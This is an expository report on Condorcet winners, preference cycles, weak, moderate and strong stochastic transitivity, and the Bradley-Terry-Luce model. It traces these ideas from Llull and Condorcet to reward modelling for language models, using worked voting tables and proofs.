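# Condorcet winners and the Bradley-Terry-Luce model: when pairwise preferences have a stable winner

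## What is a Condorcet winner?

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. The options may be candidates for office, lotteries, or a language model's answers to the same question. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who argued in 1785 that such comparisons should decide elections. The concept belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' differing preferences into one decision.

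Some groups have no Condorcet winner. One majority may prefer a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a, so every option loses to another. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the usual statistical model for paired comparisons, cannot represent such a cycle because it gives each option a single strength, and the strongest option beats all the others (ties aside). Anyone who fits the model to real judgements therefore needs to know when those judgements have a Condorcet winner, and what the model returns when they don't.

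### Reading a winner off a vote

*Voting Methods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which 21 judges rank four options. In this report, a judge is usually a person, but sometimes a language model, that compares two options and picks the better one.

| Number of judges | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c, d |
| 5 | a, c, b, d |
| 7 | b, d, c, a |
| 6 | c, b, d, a |

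Ten of the 21 judges put b above c (the 3 in the top row and the 7 in the third row), and the other 11 put c above b. The *pairwise probability* p(b,c) is the share of judges who prefer b to c, so p(b,c) is 10/21, or about 0.48, and p(c,b) is 11/21, or about 0.52. The two always sum to 1, because a judge who does not prefer b prefers c. We call p(b,c) a probability because it is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers b to c. (If a single judge answers the same question many times, p(b,c) is the share of those answers that favour b.) Counting all six pairs this way gives the table below, where each row shows how an option fares against the option at the head of each column.

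| | against a | against b | against c | against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| b | 0.62 | – | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| c | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.67 |
| d | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.33 | – |

The *majority relation* records only which option wins each pair in this table. One option beats another if its pairwise probability against it is above one half. Here c beats a, b and d; b beats a and d; and d beats a. Option a beats nothing, even though 8 judges rank it first, the most for any option. Option c is the Condorcet winner because every entry in its row exceeds one half.

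The majority relation ignores margins, so the unanimous preference for b over d counts as much as the 11–10 preference for c over b. Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's rival, wanted to count the margins too. An option's Borda score is its average pairwise probability against the others. Here b scores 0.70 and c only 0.60, so Borda would have elected b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists have not settled which of the two should win.

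In symbols, an option x is a Condorcet winner if p(x,y) > 1/2 for every other option y. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to a language model's responses to one prompt and calls the winner a *Condorcet winning response*. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, because if x and y both were, p(x,y) and p(y,x) would both exceed 1/2, but they sum to 1.

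A tie, p(x,y) = 1/2, means that neither option beats the other. Ties cannot occur when an odd number of judges each give a strict ranking, which is why many examples in this field have 3 or 21 judges.

### Cycles

The standard example of a group without a winner needs three judges and three options.

| Judge | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer a to b, judges 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and judges 2 and 3 prefer c to a. So p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) all equal 2/3, and each option wins one contest and loses another. This is a *cycle*, a chain in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first. The cycle appears only in the combined votes, since each judge's own ranking is consistent.

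The three-judge version is a later simplification. Barnett's *The French Connection* translates the passage in which Condorcet first described a cycle, which has 60 voters. 23 voters put A first, and all of them prefer B to C. Another 19 put B first, and 17 of them prefer C to A. The remaining 18 put C first, and 10 of them prefer A to B. The totals are 33 to 27 for A over B, 42 to 18 for B over C, and 35 to 25 for C over A. These majorities form a cycle even though their margins are unequal, as they would usually be in a real vote.

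A set of options can have a Condorcet winner even if some of the options form a cycle. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the first beats the second with probability 0.51, the second beats the third with 0.51, and the third beats the first with 0.54. The fourth response is the Condorcet winner because it beats the other three, with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51.

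If there are finitely many options, no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every option loses to at least one other, so we can start at any option and keep moving to one that beats the current one. Since there are finitely many options, we eventually return to one we have already visited, and the path between those two visits is a cycle.

Whether a winner exists therefore depends on whether the circle occurs at the top. The *top cycle*, also known as the Smith set, is the smallest non-empty set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. In the three-judge example it contains a, b and c, and adding an option d that all three judges rank last doesn't change it. In the four-response case it contains only the fourth response. In general, a Condorcet winner is the only member of the top cycle. Without ties, the top cycle can never have exactly two members, because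 one of them would beat the other as well as every option outside, so it would be the top cycle by itself.

The three judges' votes give no reason to choose a over b or c, since the three options are in symmetrical positions. One could choose one at random. Maximal lotteries, which are random choices that no other random choice beats on average, extend this idea to less symmetrical cases.

### In what sense the winner is stable

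If a group has chosen its Condorcet winner, any proposal to replace it with another option will fail, because a majority prefers the winner. A group with a top cycle has no such stable choice. If the three judges choose a, two of them prefer c. If they switch to c, two prefer b, and if they switch to b, two prefer a.

A Condorcet winner remains the winner when losing options are removed. In the 21-judge vote, removing d doesn't change how c compares with a and b, so c still wins. This assumes that judges compare two options the same way whatever else is on the list. If the presence of d changes how judges see b and c, removing it may change the winner. In the three-judge cycle, the winner depends on which option is removed: a wins without c, b wins without a, and c wins without b.

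The order of comparison doesn't affect a Condorcet winner either. If the group compares two options, drops the loser, compares the survivor with the next option and continues through the list, a Condorcet winner will win wherever it enters, because it never loses a comparison. With the three judges, the last option to enter always wins, so whoever sets the order in effect chooses the outcome. If a and b are compared first, a survives and then loses to c; if b and c are compared first, b survives and then loses to a.

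Adding an option, however, can leave a group without a Condorcet winner. If the three judges compare only a and b, a wins two votes to one and is the Condorcet winner. If c is added, it beats a but loses to b, so no option beats all the others. A Condorcet winner is therefore stable only relative to a list of options and a set of judges. In the 21-judge vote, b would become the winner if one of the 11 judges who prefer c to b switched to preferring b.

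### From church elections to language models

The method is older than Condorcet. Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Majorcan philosopher and theologian, wrote three accounts of how a religious community should elect its head, edited and translated in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001). In the earliest, probably from well before 1283, two candidates leave the hall, the others vote on which of them is worthier, and someone marks a dot beside the winner's letter. The community repeats this for every pair, and the candidate with the most dots takes office. A candidate who beats all the others must come first under this rule. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that an election with 16 candidates, and therefore 120 pairs, would have lasted 10 to 20 hours. By 1299 Llull had a faster procedure in which the loser of each comparison drops out. It needs only 15 votes for 16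 candidates, but it gives late entrants the advantage just described. *Ramon Llull* (Colomer, 2013) connects these schemes with the medieval Church's move from unanimity to majority rule, which raised the question of what a majority has chosen when there are more than two candidates.

Condorcet proposed that each voter should rank the candidates, and that these rankings should decide the winner of every pair. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) states the principle now named after him, that an option which defeats every other by a simple majority is "the socially optimal choice". Condorcet knew that the majorities could contradict one another, but he did not think this invalidated the method. He spent several pages of his book on what a group should do in that case.

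For most of its history, the study of Condorcet winners concerned elections, which tend to have a few options and many voters. It is being discussed again because developers now train language models on pairwise human comparisons. A model can write any number of different responses to a prompt, but only a small group of people will judge any of them.

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show annotators a prompt with two responses and ask which response is better. They use many such answers to train a *reward model*, which assigns each response a number, its reward, that tends to be higher for the responses annotators preferred. This step usually uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, with the reward as the logarithm of the strength. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far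 from the original model.

If all annotators applied one standard, the reward model would measure how well each response meets it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that once annotators really disagree, fitting a single reward becomes a way of combining preferences, and so falls within social choice theory whether or not the developers think of it that way. An old difficulty in that field is that majority preferences can form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. No assignment of rewards can agree with all three majorities, because a would need a higher reward than itself.

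### Three readings of a pairwise probability

An entry between 0 and 1 in a table of pairwise probabilities, such as p(a,b) = 0.6, has at least three possible explanations, and the table alone does not show which is correct. Arguments about cycles often go wrong by switching from one explanation to another.

The 0.6 may reflect disagreement between people, where 60 in every 100 prefer a, the other 40 prefer b, and each would give the same answer if asked again. Liu and colleagues adopt this reading and assume that every annotator has a strict ranking of the responses, so cycles arise only from combining different people's rankings. On this reading, the 40 who prefer b have made no mistake, and collecting more data will not remove the disagreement.

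The 0.6 may instead reflect inconsistency within each person. Someone who finds a and b hard to tell apart may pick a six times out of ten and b the other four. A group of such people yields the same 0.6 even if they all share the same values. Condorcet's defence of majority voting relies on a version of this idea, in which voters are all trying to identify the best decision and sometimes get it wrong. He took contradictory majorities as a sign that opinion was uncertain. He also argued that an option which beats all others is the one most likely to be best, though Young points out that this is not strictly true, since Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. Halpern and colleagues find much the same assumption in ordinary reward modelling, which treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

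To distinguish these two situations, we need more than one answer from each person. If the 0.6 comes from settled disagreement, nobody changes their answer when asked again. If it comes from 100 people who each choose a with probability 0.6, independently on each occasion, about 48 of them will change their answer (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48). Many preference datasets have no repeated questions, so we can't tell from them which situation applies.

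The figure may also be wrong, because a dataset holds a finite number of answers and can only estimate the share in the population of interest. Suppose 55% of a large population prefers a to b. In a random sample of 21 people, the majority will favour b about one time in three. A lead of 11 to 10, like the one that made c the winner in the example above, is therefore almost no evidence about the wider population, although it decides the result if those 21 people are the whole electorate. This error does shrink as answers accumulate. It is a serious problem in language-model training, where, as Halpern and colleagues stress, the comparisons cover only a sparse selection of the possible pairs and come from a small subset of evaluators. Such a dataset can contain a cycle that more answers would remove, or miss a real cycle because nobody compared one of its pairs.

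## Which kinds of transitivity guarantee a winner?

Without ties, a finite list of options lacks a Condorcet winner only if the majorities form a cycle, so any rule that excludes cycles guarantees a winner. The usual rules of this kind are forms of *stochastic transitivity*. Under ordinary transitivity, a judge who prefers a to b and b to c must prefer a to c. Stochastic transitivity applies the same idea to pairwise probabilities by setting a minimum for p(a,c) that depends on p(a,b) and p(b,c).

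### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose that p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2. The three forms then require the following:

- weak: p(a,c) ≥ 1/2
- moderate: p(a,c) ≥ min{p(a,b), p(b,c)}
- strong: p(a,c) ≥ max{p(a,b), p(b,c)}

A table of pairwise probabilities has one of these properties if the condition holds for every three options, however we label them a, b and c. Strong transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak, because the required minimum rises from weak to moderate to strong.

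| p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Strictest form that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 | strong |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | moderate |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.55 | weak |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | none (a cycle) |

The 21-judge vote, whose majorities rank the options c, b, d, a, is moderately transitive. It isn't strongly transitive, because c beats b and all 21 judges prefer b to d, but only 14 prefer c to d.

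Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that each form corresponds to a different account of how judges choose. Strong transitivity holds if every option has a utility u and p(a,b) depends only on u(a) and u(b), rising with u(a) and falling with u(b). If u(a) > u(b) > u(c), judges must then choose a over c more reliably than a over b. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model is a special case of this account.

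The moderate form allows some pairs to be harder to compare than others. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, while two with different operating systems, speeds and prices are not. The corresponding formula is p(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b))/d(a,b)), where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2 and d(a,b) measures the difficulty of the comparison. Moderate transitivity results if d behaves like a distance, so that d(a,c) is never more than d(a,b) + d(b,c). The utility gap between a and c is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the difficulty is at most the sum of the two smaller difficulties, so the ratio for a and c can't fall below both of the other ratios. If d can be any positive number for each pair, only weak transitivity remains. (Si's moderate and strong forms are slightly stricter than those above, since p(a,c) must usually exceed the minimum and not just equal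 it.)

Si cites an experiment on snacks in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. These preferences are moderately but not strongly transitive. Chocolate may be hard to compare with fruit, or the participants may have had different tastes.

### Why the weak form is enough

Assume there are finitely many options, no ties, and weak transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c, then p(a,c) is at least 1/2 by weak transitivity, and because there are no ties, a beats c.

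Let x be an option with the most wins. If some option y beat x, y would also beat everything x beats, and so would have at least one more win than x. That contradicts the choice of x, so nothing beats x. Without ties, x therefore beats every other option, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

Removing x and repeating the argument on the remaining options gives a second-placed option, then a third, and so on. Weak transitivity therefore guarantees a full ranking, in which each option beats every option below it.

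The stronger forms of transitivity make a winner easier to find, though they aren't needed for one to exist. Under strong transitivity, if the winner w beats b and b beats c, then p(w,c) is at least p(b,c), so no option does better against c than w does. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) study algorithms that look for the winner by choosing which pair to compare next. They point out that when the options merely have a ranking, the winner may not be every other option's strongest opponent. In the 21-judge vote, for example, c is the winner, but d does worst against b.

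Strong transitivity also guarantees that the Condorcet winner has the highest Borda score, because the winner beats each rival and does at least as well as that rival against every third option. Moderate transitivity does not guarantee this. In the same vote, c is the Condorcet winner but b has the higher Borda score.

Strong transitivity also has a statistical advantage. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, under strong transitivity, the error in estimating a table of pairwise probabilities can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of options n grows. Moderate and weak transitivity do not allow meaningful estimation in the same setting.

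Some conditions that look stricter than weak transitivity do not guarantee a winner. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tests language models for weak transitivity and for two conditions of its own, which replace 1/2 with 0.75 or 0.9 throughout. The paper describes these as more demanding. But each applies only when p(a,b) and p(b,c) both reach the higher threshold, so the three-judge cycle, with its majorities of 2/3, satisfies both automatically. A model could pass the 0.75 and 0.9 tests and still have no Condorcet winner among its options.

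### Ties and infinite lists

The proof used both of its extra assumptions. If a and b are the only options and p(a,b) = 1/2, weak transitivity holds but neither option beats the other. More generally, when ties are possible, weak transitivity ranks groups of options, with ties inside each group. There is a Condorcet winner only if the top group has a single member. Otherwise, we can say only that no option beats any member of the top group. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) calls an unbeaten option a *weak Condorcet winner*, and there can be several.

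The wording of the definition also matters when there are ties. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) applies transitivity only to strict wins, so if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both above 1/2, p(a,c) must be too. Suppose that a ties with both b and c, while b beats c. This satisfies the strict-win version, because there is only one win, but it violates the version with "at least 1/2", which requires c to be at least as good as b because c ties with a and a ties with b. Both versions guarantee an unbeaten option in a finite list, since each excludes cycles of strict wins.

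With infinitely many options, even the BTL model can fail to produce a winner. If the options have strengths of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, each option loses to the next, so none beats all the others, although there are no ties and no cycles. This rarely matters in practice. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, assume a finite set throughout because any experiment uses one, and a language model with a limit on response length has only finitely many possible responses.

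### Every cycle contains a cycle of three

If there are no ties, weak transitivity rules out cycles of any length, even though it is a condition on only three options at a time. This is because any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves. Liu and colleagues prove this as follows.

Suppose the shortest cycle in the majority relation has four or more options, so that a₁ beats a₂, a₂ beats a₃, and so on up to aᵣ, which beats a₁. If aᵣ beats a₂, then the options from a₂ to aᵣ form a cycle without a₁. If a₂ beats aᵣ, then a₁, a₂ and aᵣ form a cycle of three, because a₁ beats a₂ and aᵣ beats a₁. Both cases give a cycle shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible, so the shortest cycle must have three options.

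So we need to check only 10 sets of three to look for cycles among five options, and 560 sets for 16 options.

The argument fails if a₂ and aᵣ can tie. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four judges rank four options as abcd, dabc, cdab and bcda. By three votes to one, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. The other two pairs, a with c and b with d, tie at two votes each, so no three options form a cycle even though all four do.

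Cycles of three show whether a table is transitive, but counting them is a poor way to measure how far it is from transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine options numbered from 0 to 101, where the larger number always wins, with one exception. If 0 beats 2, there is one cycle of three. If 0 instead beats 101, there are 100, because every option from 1 to 100 loses to 101 and beats 0. Both cases are one reversed pair away from a perfect ranking, but 101 still beats everything in the first case, while the second has no Condorcet winner.

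### When a reward can match every majority

A reward model gives each response a single number. Liu and colleagues say that a reward r *captures* the preferences if it agrees with every majority, meaning that r(a) > r(b) whenever p(a,b) > 1/2. They prove that, for finitely many responses without ties, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

If the majorities form a cycle, no reward can order every pair as the majority does, because a response in the cycle would need a higher reward than itself. If there is no cycle, then whenever a beats b and b beats c, a must beat c, since otherwise the three would form a cycle. Weak transitivity therefore holds, and the majorities rank all n responses. Giving the top response a reward of n, the next n − 1, and so on down to 1 then orders every pair as the majority does. Song and colleagues state a version that covers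 ties, in which weak transitivity is necessary and sufficient for the existence of a utility u such that u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when p(a,b) ≥ 1/2.

These results concern only the order of the options. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 give the correct order for a group whose three majorities are all 51%, and for one whose majorities are all 99%. They also give the correct order for the table p(a,b) = 0.9, p(b,c) = 0.9, p(a,c) = 0.6. With these rewards, however, the BTL model predicts 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, which matches none of the three probabilities in the table. The absence of cycles therefore does not show that a BTL model describes the judgements well. But no reward model can represent a cycle, however it turns rewards into probabilities.

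### A winner without transitivity

Transitivity guarantees a winner, but a winner can exist without it. The four-response case that Liu and colleagues constructed has these pairwise probabilities:

| | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 | against y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y2 | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| y4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

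No reward can capture these preferences, because y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle, even though y4 beats them all. By the theorem's standard, this is a failure of reward models, but how much it matters depends on what the reward is for. A reward that ranks the responses y4, y3, y1, y2 disagrees with only one of the six majorities, the 51% who prefer y2 to y3. That error doesn't matter to someone who wants only the best response, because the reward still ranks y4 first.

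Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, there is exactly one way to divide a finite set of options into tiers so that every option beats everything in the tiers below, and each tier is either a single option or a group with a cycle running through all its members. In the table above, y4 alone is the top tier, and the other three responses form the tier below. The top tier is the top cycle, so a Condorcet winner exists exactly when that tier has one member. Weak transitivity is a much stronger condition because it requires every tier to have one member.

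Leaving ties aside, a finite table of pairwise probabilities therefore falls into one of four cases.

| Case | Example | Is there a Condorcet winner? | Can a reward match every majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL holds | strengths 4, 2 and 1, which give p(a,b) = 0.67, p(b,c) = 0.67, p(a,c) = 0.80 | yes | yes, and BTL also gives the exact probabilities |
| Transitive, but not BTL | the 21-judge vote | yes | yes, but BTL can't give the exact probabilities |
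| Cyclic, with a winner | the four-response table | yes | no |
| Cyclic, without a winner | the three-judge vote | no | no |

With three options the third case can't arise, because a cycle includes all three and leaves no option to be the winner. Four options have six pairs, so there are 64 possible majority relations without ties. Of these, 24 are rankings, 8 have a winner and a cycle among the other three options, and 32 have no winner. Five options allow 1,024 relations, of which 120 are rankings, 200 are cyclic with a winner and 704 have no winner. These counts only cover what is possible, and some relations may be much more common than others in real judgements.

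### The triangle inequality

We can also ask whether a table could have come from judges who each have a consistent ranking. Suppose that 90% of judges prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c. At most 10% lack the first preference and at most 10% lack the second, so at least 80% have both. If their rankings are consistent, all of these judges prefer a to c. The same reasoning with any other percentages gives the *triangle inequality*:

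p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1

Every mixture of consistent rankings satisfies the triangle inequality, for any three options in any order. The mixture may come from many people or from one person whose ranking changes. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she is teaching that day. She chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a two-thirds of the time each. Her choices form a cycle even though her ranking on any given day is consistent. A colleague chooses a over b and b over c 90% of the time each, but a over c only 70% of the time. These choices are weakly transitive, but no mixture of rankings can produce them, because the last figure would have to be at least 80%.

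Neither weak transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other, as Song and colleagues also note. The three-judge vote has a cycle but satisfies the triangle inequality exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The table with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 is weakly transitive but breaks the inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. Si suggests that a table like this could arise when a judge finds a and c hard to compare and chooses between them almost at random, but chooses reliably in the two easier comparisons.

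The inequality can be written as a sum around a cycle. For any three options, p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) must lie between 1 and 2, because a consistent ranking agrees with either one or two of these preferences. So if consistent rankings produce a cycle of three, its majorities average at most two-thirds. Four judges with strict rankings can never produce such a cycle, because each majority would need at least three of the four votes, and three majorities of 3/4 add up to 2.25, which is above the limit of 2.

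Si compares how much the two conditions allow. If we think of each possible three-option table as a point in a cube, weak transitivity holds in 75% of the cube and the triangle inequality in 67%. The overlap is large. Five-sixths of the weakly transitive tables satisfy the inequality, and five-sixths of the cyclic tables break it. (These figures treat all tables as equally likely, which real judgements are not.)

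Moderate transitivity, unlike the weak form, implies the triangle inequality. If p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c), then p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) is at most the larger of those two, which can't exceed 1. Regenwetter and colleagues note that for up to five options, the triangle inequalities are also sufficient, so any table that satisfies all of them can come from some mixture of rankings. A moderately transitive table of five or fewer options can therefore always come from a group whose members each have a fixed ranking but disagree with one another, so it isn't evidence that individual judges are inconsistent.

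This is not true of longer lists, even under strong transitivity. Si gives an example with seven ordered options, where each option beats the next two below it only slightly more than half the time, and beats those further down almost always. The table is strongly transitive, but no mixture of rankings can produce it. Nearly half the judges would have to put the third option above the first, and nearly half would have to put the fifth above the third. Hardly any judge could do both, since that would mean putting the fifth above the first. Each such restriction can be satisfied on its own, but with seven options there are too many to satisfy together.

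## Why does the Bradley-Terry-Luce model always imply a winner?

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model gives each option a positive strength s and sets

p(a,b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b))

If s(a) is larger than s(b), this fraction is above one half, so a beats b. If one option on a finite list is stronger than all the others, it beats each of them and is the Condorcet winner. The proof is short because the formula already ranks the options by strength. It is less obvious why anyone would adopt the formula, or how much more it assumes than is needed to guarantee a winner.

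The table shows what the model gives for four options with strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1.

| | Strength | Reward | against a | against b | against c | against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 2.08 | – | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| b | 4 | 1.39 | 0.33 | – | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| c | 2 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.33 | – | 0.67 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | – |

The reward r is the natural logarithm of the strength. In terms of rewards, the formula becomes

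p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

so the pairwise probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The curve that turns the gap into a probability is the logistic function. Strengths of 80, 40, 20 and 10 would give the same table, since only their ratios matter, and so would adding 5 to every reward. A reward therefore shows how an option compares with the others on the list, and nothing about whether any of them is good.

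### From chess tournaments to a theory of choice

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, published the model in 1929 to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs never met. Counting wins can be unfair in such a tournament, because some players face harder opponents than others. Zermelo instead looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. Few people noticed his work, and in 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the same model for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. Bradley and Terry also rediscovered one of Zermelo's results about fitting the model, as Halpern and colleagues note. Chess players now know the model as the Elo rating, which uses a different scale, where doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points.

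In 1959, the American psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from a different starting point, a principle about how choices from different lists should relate to one another. The strengths follow from that principle.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's *choice axiom* applies to a judge who picks one option from a list and doesn't always pick the same one. It requires that removing some options not change the relative chances of the rest. For example, a judge who picks *a* twice as often as *b* from a long list must also pick *a* twice as often as *b* when they are the only two options.

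Let P(x) be the probability that the judge picks x from the full list, and assume it is never zero. If only a and b remain, their probabilities must keep the ratio P(a) to P(b) and add up to 1, so the judge picks a with probability P(a)/(P(a) + P(b)). This is the BTL formula with P as the strength. By the same reasoning, the probability of picking an option from a list of any length is its strength divided by the total strength on the list. With strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, the judge picks a from the full list with probability 8/15, and from a and b alone with probability 8/12.

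Under the axiom, the Condorcet winner is also the option that judges pick most often from the whole list. Real votes can easily violate this. In the 21-judge vote, option a has the most first places but loses every pairwise comparison.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, derive Luce's formula from a condition that seems weaker. Suppose a judge is more likely to pick something from group A when the alternatives are group C than to pick something from group B when the alternatives are C. The condition requires this to stay true when any other group D replaces C. It restricts only which of the two probabilities is larger, not their sizes, but if the options are varied enough, only Luce's formula satisfies it.

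### The same formula from random errors

The second derivation starts from a judge who perceives each option's reward with a random error and picks whichever option seems better at the time. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that an error is at most x is exp(−e^−x), the judge's choices again follow the BTL model. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the result to Holman and Marley and gives a proof equivalent to a race between the options.

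We can write the error for option a as −ln Y(a). If the error is Gumbel, Y(a) has an exponential distribution, the standard description of the waiting time for a random event. The perceived value of a is then ln s(a) − ln Y(a), which exceeds that of b exactly when Y(a)/s(a) is smaller than Y(b)/s(b). Y(a)/s(a) is the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of s(a), so the judge in effect picks the option whose event happens first. If events for a arrive at 8 per hour and events for b at 4 per hour, the first to arrive is for a with probability 8/12. With all four options, an event for a comes first with probability 8/15, as the choice axiom requires.

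Yellott asked whether independent errors with some other distribution, the same for every option, would also produce the BTL formula. Some do for pairwise comparisons, but when the judge also chooses from lists of three, only the Gumbel distribution is consistent with the choice axiom. Pairwise data alone therefore cannot show that the axiom holds, even if they fit the BTL formula perfectly.

Yellott also found a simpler reason to single out the Gumbel distribution. Someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably choose coffee just as often if there are ten identical servings of each. Among models with independent errors, only the one with Gumbel errors guarantees this.

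The random part can also represent differences between people. Suppose each member of a large population has a fixed deviation from the common reward for every option, and these deviations follow the Gumbel distribution. Each person then has a consistent ranking, and the share who prefer a to b is s(a)/(s(a) + s(b)). So any BTL table can come from judges who disagree with each other but are individually consistent, which is not true of every strongly transitive table. The population has a Condorcet winner, although a small panel drawn from it may not.

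### Strong transitivity from the log-odds

The odds of a over b are p(a,b)/p(b,a), which in the BTL model equals s(a)/s(b). The logarithm of the odds is therefore the difference in rewards:

L(a,b) = r(a) − r(b)

Adding L(a,b) and L(b,c) cancels r(b), which leaves L(a,c) = L(a,b) + L(b,c). The log-odds are *additive*.

Suppose p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2. Their log-odds are then zero or more, so the sum, which is the log-odds of p(a,c), is at least as large as either of them. Since a higher log-odds means a higher probability, p(a,c) is at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c), as strong transitivity requires.

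In a population that fits the BTL model, the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score, as in any strongly transitive table.

### What else the formula assumes

Additivity is a much stricter condition than strong transitivity, because it fixes p(a,c) exactly, given p(a,b) and p(b,c). A table in which all three probabilities are 0.7 is strongly transitive, since p(a,c) is at least as large as the other two. But under the BTL model the odds multiply, so odds of 7 to 3 for a over b and for b over c imply odds of 49 to 9 for a over c. The model therefore requires p(a,c) to be 49/58, or about 0.84.

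The requirement has a symmetrical form, the *product rule*:

p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) = p(b,a) p(c,b) p(a,c)

The equation holds in the BTL model because dividing the left side by the right gives s(a)/s(b) × s(b)/s(c) × s(c)/s(a), which equals 1. It fails in the table of 0.7s, where the left side is 0.147 and the right side is 0.063.

The rule means that, under the BTL model, cyclic answers can occur by chance but are equally likely in either direction. Suppose three randomly chosen judges each compare a different pair from a, b and c. With strengths 8, 4 and 2, their answers form a cycle in about 18% of cases, and half of those cycles run each way. In the three-judge vote from the beginning of this report, where each majority is 2/3, one direction is eight times as likely as the other.

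If no pairwise probability is 0 or 1, the product rule is also enough to guarantee that a BTL model fits. Choose any option d, give it a strength of 1, and set the strength of every other option x to its odds against d. The product rule for a, b and d then makes the odds of a over b equal to s(a)/s(b), as the model requires. (Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 never fit, because strengths are positive. The unanimous preference for b over d in the 21-judge vote is already outside the model.)

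The BTL model is more restrictive than a general table of pairwise probabilities. For n options, the table has n(n − 1)/2 probabilities, and each can take any value. The model has only n − 1 free parameters, because one of the n strengths just sets the scale.

| Options | Pairwise probabilities | Free numbers in BTL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |

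The model is appealing largely because it needs only one strength per option. A few comparisons per option can be enough to estimate these strengths, which then give a probability for every pair, including pairs that nobody compared. The probabilities for those uncompared pairs come from the product rule, not from any judge.

When some pairs are missing, the data may not include any three items that were all compared with each other. If judges compared only a with b, b with c, c with d and d with a, we can still test the product rule on the loop of all four. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* extends the rule to loops of any length and to choices among more than two items. If the comparisons form no loop, the rule places no constraint on them, and a BTL model fits any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

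### The winner doesn't depend on the logistic curve

A model doesn't need the logistic curve to imply a winner. Suppose only that p(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)), where u gives each option a single score and F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. The option with the highest score still beats all the others, and strong transitivity still holds. Halpern and colleagues describe reward learning in this general form, with the logistic curve as the usual choice of F.

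The best-known alternative, which the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, is older than any of the versions above. It assumes that each option produces a varying impression in the judge's mind, and that the judge picks the option with the stronger impression. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the impressions follow normal distributions with equal variances, so F is the normal curve. Richard Dawkins proposed another model in 1969, in which each option has a threshold and the judge has a fluctuating level of excitation. If the level is between the two thresholds, the judge picks the option with the lower one. If it is above both, the judge picks at random, and if it is below both, the judge waits for another level.

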